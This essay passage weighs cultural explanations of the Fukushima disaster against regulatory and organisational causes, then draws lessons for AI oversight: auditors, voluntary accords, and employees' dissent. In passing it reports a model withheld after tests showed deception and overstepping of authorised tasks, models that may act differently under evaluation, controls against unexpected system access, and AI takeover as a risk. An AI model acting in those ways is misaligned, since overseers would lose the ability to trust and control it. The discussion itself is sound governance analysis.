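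Briefing papers by TEPCO's engineers from June 2008, summarised in the High Court's judgment, show that the companies treated the 2002 earthquake assessment differently. Japan Atomic Power was planning its response on the assumption that the assessment was right. Tohoku Electric thought it need not treat the assessment as certain and intended to consult academics about this view. Its Onagawa plant survived mainly because of the height of the site, which the company had chosen decades earlier. Onagawa's survival is therefore weak evidence that Tohoku Electric was more receptive to new warnings in 2008 than TEPCO was.

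Japanese managers ran all three plants, so their shared culture cannot by itself explain why one plant melted down and the others did not. The explanation has to include some difference between the plants, such as the height of the ground or how the company responded to a warning.

A national trait could still help to explain why Japanese plants were less protected on average, or why it was so hard to correct a bad decision once a company had made it. Deference might also magnify the effect of whoever is in charge, because few people would object to an executive's decision, whether it was a cautious one to build on high ground or a careless one to go without a seawall. Culture would then have a role, but a smaller one than "fundamental causes" suggests. The plant comparison does not test whether it had one.

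### What happened in other countries

The best evidence that foreigners would have acted differently is that European countries significantly strengthened their plants against extreme external events after a flood struck the Blayais plant in France in 1999. James Acton and Mark Hibbs, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2012), noted that Japanese operators knew of this and that TEPCO could and should have upgraded Fukushima Daiichi. The French had not prepared properly for a flood before 1999 either, but other European countries learned from the accident in France and Japan did not. This supports Kurokawa's charge of insularity better than his charge of obedience.

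The American record is more mixed. In *Disowning Fukushima*, John Downer (2013) writes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had guidelines for severe accidents but left training in them voluntary. At the time of the Fukushima accident, American operators did not have to show that they knew the guidelines, and a 2011 audit found that plants had largely neglected them. Japan had made a similar choice in 1991, when it left preparation for severe accidents to the companies. Downer also points out that many countries build several reactors on one site because it is cheaper and politically easier, even though an accident at one can then spread to the others or keep workers away from them, as it did at Fukushima.

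Curtis compared the accident to the American financial collapse after the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008, and to the resistance to reform that followed. The commission had found that people put their organisation's interests ahead of the public's. If that was Japanese culture, Curtis wrote, "then we are all Japanese". Kasza replied that corporate irresponsibility can occur everywhere and still be affected by culture, perhaps in different ways in different places. Both can be right. The American collapse is evidence that a disaster of this general kind does not require Japanese traits, but such traits could still have contributed in Japan.

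### Responsibility and the courts

Curtis objected to the cultural explanation mainly on moral grounds. He called it "the ultimate cop-out", because if culture explains what people do, nobody has to take responsibility for it. Slater thought this confused an explanation with an excuse. Religion may really influence someone to kill, but accepting that doesn't excuse the killing. Slater agreed that anyone who used culture to absolve individuals deserved to be challenged.

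Kurokawa came close to excusing the people in charge when he wrote that others in the same posts might have done no better. He could reply that he was spreading responsibility more widely, since he criticised many individuals and asked every Japanese citizen to reflect. But a whole nation cannot resign or pay damages. In *10 years after Fukushima, outdated nuclear power plants are still the norm*, Kurokawa and Meshkati named lax regulation and TEPCO's ineffective safety culture as the root causes. Safety culture means the habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk, so TEPCO's managers can answer for the company's.

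The criminal case against TEPCO's executives depended on whether they could have foreseen the tsunami. Public prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel forced a trial over the deaths of 44 elderly patients during or after the evacuation. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Supreme Court finalized the acquittals of two former vice-presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, on 5 March 2025. The case against the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had ended when he died the previous October. According to the Associated Press in Newsday, the court held that the 2002 assessment was not considered reliable and that TEPCO's officials could not have predicted such a tsunami from it.

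Shareholders had more success for a time. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen to cover compensation for victims, decontamination and decommissioning of the plant. It found that a fifth had also failed in his duty, but that by then he could not have prevented the accident. AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) describes the award as probably the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit. The Tokyo High Court overturned it on 6 June 2025, and the shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

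The High Court's judgment contains evidence for both sides. The earthquake headquarters had graded the reliability of its own assessment "somewhat low", on both where a tsunami earthquake might occur and how likely it was. Before the assessment was published, the Cabinet Office's disaster staff had argued that the evidence was too weak to justify large spending, and they got a caveat added. But seismologists surveyed in 2004 gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that it would not happen off Fukushima.

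Such a probability may be too uncertain to make someone personally liable but still be reason enough to waterproof a generator. So the rulings do not refute the commission's view that people should have prevented the accident. But Curtis's demand for individual responsibility has mostly failed in court, for reasons unrelated to culture. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, complained in IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* that the ruling would leave nobody liable for any safety negligence, since nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis.

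### Chernobyl and the reassurance of other countries

A cultural explanation can also make foreigners complacent. Nakai quotes a July 2012 Financial Times report that compared the "Made in Japan" explanation to Japan's reaction to Chernobyl. Japanese policymakers and engineers had found it easier to blame Soviet design and operation than to question the safety of their own plants. The newspaper warned other countries not to repeat the mistake.

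Two insiders support the comparison. Kitamura writes that after Chernobyl the Japanese nuclear industry ran a publicity campaign stressing that Japan's reactors and social system differed from the Soviet Union's, while Japan fell behind the West in preparing for severe accidents. Gregory Clark, a foreigner, sat on Japan's nuclear safety committees for three years in the decade before Fukushima. In a letter to the Financial Times, *My time in Japan’s closed nuclear village* (2012), he recalled that committee members were repeatedly told that the Americans and Soviets lacked Japan's thoroughness and attention to quality.

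Some of the Soviet differences were real, such as the Chernobyl reactor's dangerous design, which Japan's commercial reactors did not share. This is partly why the reasoning was so persuasive. Every accident has local features, and people who want reassurance can treat them as the whole cause. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich made a similar point in Purdue University's *Prof: Be wary of calling Japan's nuclear disaster a cultural problem* (2012), saying that calling a problem cultural implies either that it is too big to fix or that only one country has it.

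Downer argues more broadly that governments accept nuclear power on the understanding that experts can calculate the chance of a catastrophic accident and that it is negligible. We expect some aeroplanes to crash and plan for it, but we treat reactors more like dams or bridges, which are not supposed to fail at all. A meltdown should therefore damage confidence in the calculations everywhere, but Downer argues that it doesn't, because accounts of Fukushima let experts "disown" the accident. If the cause was particular to Japan, experts in other countries have no reason to doubt the calculations for their own plants.

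Downer overstates how similar countries were when he writes that very few observers thought other nations substantially better prepared for a meltdown. Acton and Hibbs found that some countries, especially in Europe, had protected their plants much better against the kind of event that caused the Fukushima accident. Lipscy and his co-authors also found differences between countries, but in a Washington Post column, Lipscy and colleagues still called for higher seawalls and better-protected generators at American plants.

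Downer's argument is also about how the cultural explanation serves its audience, but a convenient explanation can still be true. Regulatory capture can be a convenient explanation too. A foreign regulator can read the commission's conclusions, decide that it is more independent than NISA was, and feel as safe as if the cause had been Japanese obedience. The difference is that outsiders can check a regulator's independence, for instance by asking who does its calculations and how often it has forced a company to spend money on safety.

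## What the case can teach AI regulators and AI companies

Few writers on AI have drawn on Fukushima, so most of the comparisons below do not come from their work. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use the accident most directly, in *Catastrophic Liability*. Citing research by Juraku and Sugawara, they argue that Japanese nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so that serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. They fear the same problem at the companies that build the most capable AI models, especially with models that a company uses internally, which regulators cannot see. They want companies to document how they weigh risks and why they accept them.

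The diagnosis fits how TEPCO handled its tsunami estimate, but the remedy fits the case less well. NISA asked for documentation on station blackout, but only to support a decision it had already made. Kierans and colleagues also expect good records to protect a careful company in court. TEPCO feared that acknowledging a risk would instead help its opponents, and an AI company's lawyers could easily think the same.

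*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists Fukushima among disasters whose hazards people knew about beforehand but did not act on. Kierans and colleagues compare a meltdown to a takeover by an AI system with the wrong goals, whereas Kroll and colleagues look for risk in how organisations build and use AI, and refuse to treat AI itself as the disaster. Both kinds of harm become more likely if a company ignores its own warnings, so the organisational lesson is useful on either view.

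Nuclear power and AI are very different technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and collects the usual objections: AI is software and hard to monitor, it develops faster, private companies lead it, and there is no consensus about its risks. Hatz replies that a cautionary lesson does not require the two fields to be closely alike. That seems right, but the lesson is useful only if what went wrong in the nuclear industry could also go wrong in AI.

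### Dependence on the companies' expertise

NISA knew less about the plants than TEPCO did, and the gap between regulators and companies may be wider in AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that people learn to evaluate the most advanced models by building them, so the expertise is concentrated in the companies, and outsiders fall further behind with each year of progress.

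The Japan AI Safety Institute is short of staff. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) reports a staff of about 30 in March 2026, including part-timers, compared with about 60 at its American counterpart and 200 at the British one. Specialists are scarce, and limits on civil servants' pay make it harder to hire them. A government plan from December 2025 calls for roughly doubling the staff immediately.

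AI regulators can test for some dangers more directly than nuclear regulators can. NISA could not subject Fukushima Daiichi to a tsunami, and its successor relied on Chubu Electric's earthquake calculations at Hamaoka. An AI institute with access to a model can give it dangerous tasks and observe the results itself instead of relying on the company's account. But the company has to grant that access, and the model has to behave in the test as it would in use. Barkett and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot yet verify that it does. They add that engineers can measure the damage to a worn seal, but with AI it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning at all.

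There is little research on capture in AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned information management. Seven mentioned cultural capture through status. The Kurokawa commission had offered less evidence for this form of capture than for any other.

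These interviews record what experts believed two years ago. The commission could demand internal documents from TEPCO and NISA, and no inquiry into AI policy has published evidence of that kind. Later work has not supplied such evidence either. Barkett and colleagues call the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms they find in AI, but they concede that their evidence is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

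### Oversight housed with promotion

The commission wanted the nuclear regulator out of METI because METI promoted nuclear power. The secretariat of the Japan AI Safety Institute is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is under METI. The parallel is not exact, because the Cabinet Office and a dozen or so ministries and agencies jointly direct the institute's work. But the institute's role does include promotion, since it describes its purpose as both addressing risks and driving innovation.

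Britain and the United States made similar choices. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce. When they were founded, none of the three bodies could license a model or stop its release.

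That lack of power is the main difference between such an institute and NISA. An institute that sets no binding deadlines has none to relax for a company, so regulatory capture in the full sense hardly applies to it. It could still soften its guidance or findings to please the industry.

An agency's lack of power to punish can even be useful when it collects incident reports. In American aviation, the space agency NASA runs a voluntary reporting system on behalf of the aviation regulator, and people trust it partly because NASA cannot punish them. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that might make them look bad. NISA, which kept no records of its tsunami evaluations, may have had a similar motive.

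Information gathered this way prevents accidents only if another body can act on it, which is doubtful in Japan. *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how official documents had recommended new rules for large models before the political mood changed in the United States and Europe. The law Japan passed in 2025 is an act on the "promotion" of AI research, development and use. If the institute found a dangerous model, the government might have no binding rule to apply to it.

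The American government has also given one body both jobs. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), President Trump's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", is to report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities, and is meant to prevent too much regulation. It is now agreeing safety deadlines with the companies.

### Safety measures left to the companies

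SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. It had no deadlines until President Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the terms. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for internal controls. This should ensure, among other things, that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

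Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

This resembles Japan's 1991 decision to leave planning for severe accidents to the operators, whose plans left out earthquakes and tsunamis. In The Conversation's *10 years after Fukushima, safety is still nuclear power's greatest challenge*, Kurokawa and Meshkati quote the commission's complaint that regulators were "letting operators apply regulations on a voluntary basis". Companies also write the standards under the accord, and an auditor who checks a company against its own standards may never ask about a danger those standards omit.

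Outside auditors are still an improvement on what TEPCO had, if they are competent and free to report what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports a shortage of organisations qualified to audit the most advanced AI companies, but expects demand to create more, as it did with laboratories that test consumer products. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who are not funded by the company, do not depend on it for access and can publish what they find, whereas under the accord each company hires its own.

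American AI policy relies more on voluntary measures than nuclear regulation does. Japanese operators at least needed the state's permission to run a reactor. AI companies also face more competition than TEPCO, a regional monopoly that could have built a seawall without losing customers to a rival. An AI company that delays a model may lose business within weeks. Common deadlines for six competitors reduce that problem, although companies outside the accord can ignore them.

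According to Wei and Heim, by November 2025 China, the European Union, South Korea and California had already adopted laws on reporting AI incidents, though the EU's had yet to take effect. California's SB-53, from September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state. These laws mostly help after something has gone wrong, but in Japan the companies and the regulator had the main warning years before the accident.

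### The obligation to dissent

Sakon Uda, a management consultant who was the inquiry's project manager, drew a lesson for companies about disagreement. His later book, whose Japanese title means "Why Organizations Without Dissent Make Mistakes", argues that members of an organisation have an obligation to dissent. Anyone who disagrees must say so, whatever their age or rank, and keeping quiet about a mistake is a failure to do the job.

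In *My ‘Epilogue’ of Mr Uda’s Book ‘Obligation to Dissent’*, Kurokawa insists that Uda took the idea from long experience of reforming organisations, not from theories about the Japanese character. He also cites an American model, Jack Welch of General Electric. But he soon returns to the national explanation, calling groupthink a problem in many countries that is "especially prominent in Japan". He even suggests that Japanese grammar contributes to it, because a speaker can watch the listener's face before deciding whether to end the sentence with yes or no.

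His better argument is that people who join TEPCO or a ministry expect to stay for life, so they have a lot to lose by annoying their superiors. If that is the cause, AI companies should have less of a problem. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts can choose between employers and do leave firms they consider unserious about safety. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers have left and criticised the company in public. Leaving is easier than dissenting in a company where you expect to spend your whole career, but critics who leave can no longer take part in the company's decisions.

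It is unclear how much difference the obligation would have made at TEPCO. Sakae Muto already knew the engineers' calculations when he postponed the decision on the tsunami. The engineers could have objected again, but he had no duty to answer them. Barkett and colleagues propose requiring companies to record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release the product.

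Compulsory dissent can also become a formality. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the objections were insincere. If everyone at a meeting must object to something, it may be hard to tell an engineer with a serious warning from colleagues who object only because they have to.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave eight of twelve AI companies 10% or less on one measure of risk culture. It also found that companies differ widely in their commitments to let employees speak up. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 arguably made the strongest ones. But these scores rate published documents, so they don't measure whether a company that promises anonymous reporting acts on the reports.

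OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it is to judge such promises from outside. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was the job.

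The public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. If OpenAI is right, the case is about confidentiality and reveals little about dissent, but if the researchers are right, the company punished them for the openness that outside evaluation requires. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees decide whether to speak up based on what they think happened to their colleagues.

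Uda's principle covers disagreement inside an organisation but gives little guidance on whom an employee may tell outside it, which is partly a legal question. As enacted, California's SB-53 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when these employees have reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with authority to deal with it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's AI Act extends the union's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act.

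The Californian protection is narrow. It does not list private evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so it may not help a researcher in a dispute over what to tell METR. An employee who worries about a lesser danger, or who works on something other than safety, would have to rely on more general laws.

OpenAI recently acted on a safety warning by dropping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

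TEPCO did the reverse with its tsunami estimate in 2008. The difference may have less to do with how freely people spoke at the two companies than with OpenAI having a standard that its model had to meet before release. Kroll and colleagues think a concern is much more likely to prevent harm if the organisation has agreed in advance to treat it as decisive. OpenAI also had less to lose. It could release a later model, and did so in November, while TEPCO faced the possible closure of working reactors. OpenAI set the standard itself, so it could lower it next time.

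### When people speak up and lose

American disasters show most clearly why the lesson about deference can mislead. Barkett and colleagues recount how, the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching because they feared the cold would make the seals fail. The launch had already been delayed several times, and over the years the burden of proof had reversed, so the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe. Managers overruled them. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, engineers at the aviation regulator had also raised concerns about certification, and their managers overruled them.

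The engineers in these cases were not too obedient to object, but they lost because other people had the authority to decide and strong reasons to go ahead. Barkett and colleagues chose famous failures, and an objection that prevents an accident leaves much less of a record, so their cases do not show how often dissent works. They do show that a company can have outspoken staff and still make TEPCO's mistake.

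A company can also change a risk calculation instead of silencing the person who made it. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank that showed rising interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. TEPCO's request for a new tsunami study let it put off acting on the risk for a similar length of time.

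An AI company could check whether it is drifting in this direction by looking at when its safety rules change. Barkett and colleagues suggest that a company that is learning will revise its policies after new safety information, while one that is drifting will revise them after a competitor's move. Outsiders can check this too, because several companies publish their policies and revisions.

The cultural explanation makes such checks seem less necessary. An American manager who reads that obedience caused Fukushima may feel safe because people in their own office argue, much as Japanese engineers felt safe after Chernobyl. AI companies may also feel reassured because several of them talk about the dangers of AI more than anyone else. Barkett and colleagues accept that this awareness distinguishes these companies from NASA or Boeing, but doubt that it is enough while the pressure to release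 products remains.

Governments can also wrongly dismiss lessons from abroad, as NISA did when it failed to pass American safety measures on to TEPCO. The AI institutes now share testing methods through an international network and run joint exercises, which should make it harder to dismiss what another country has learned. But under the reporting laws in China, the EU and California, incident reports go to each jurisdiction's own authorities. A warning from one jurisdiction will help the others only if it is shared and someone abroad thinks it applies to them.
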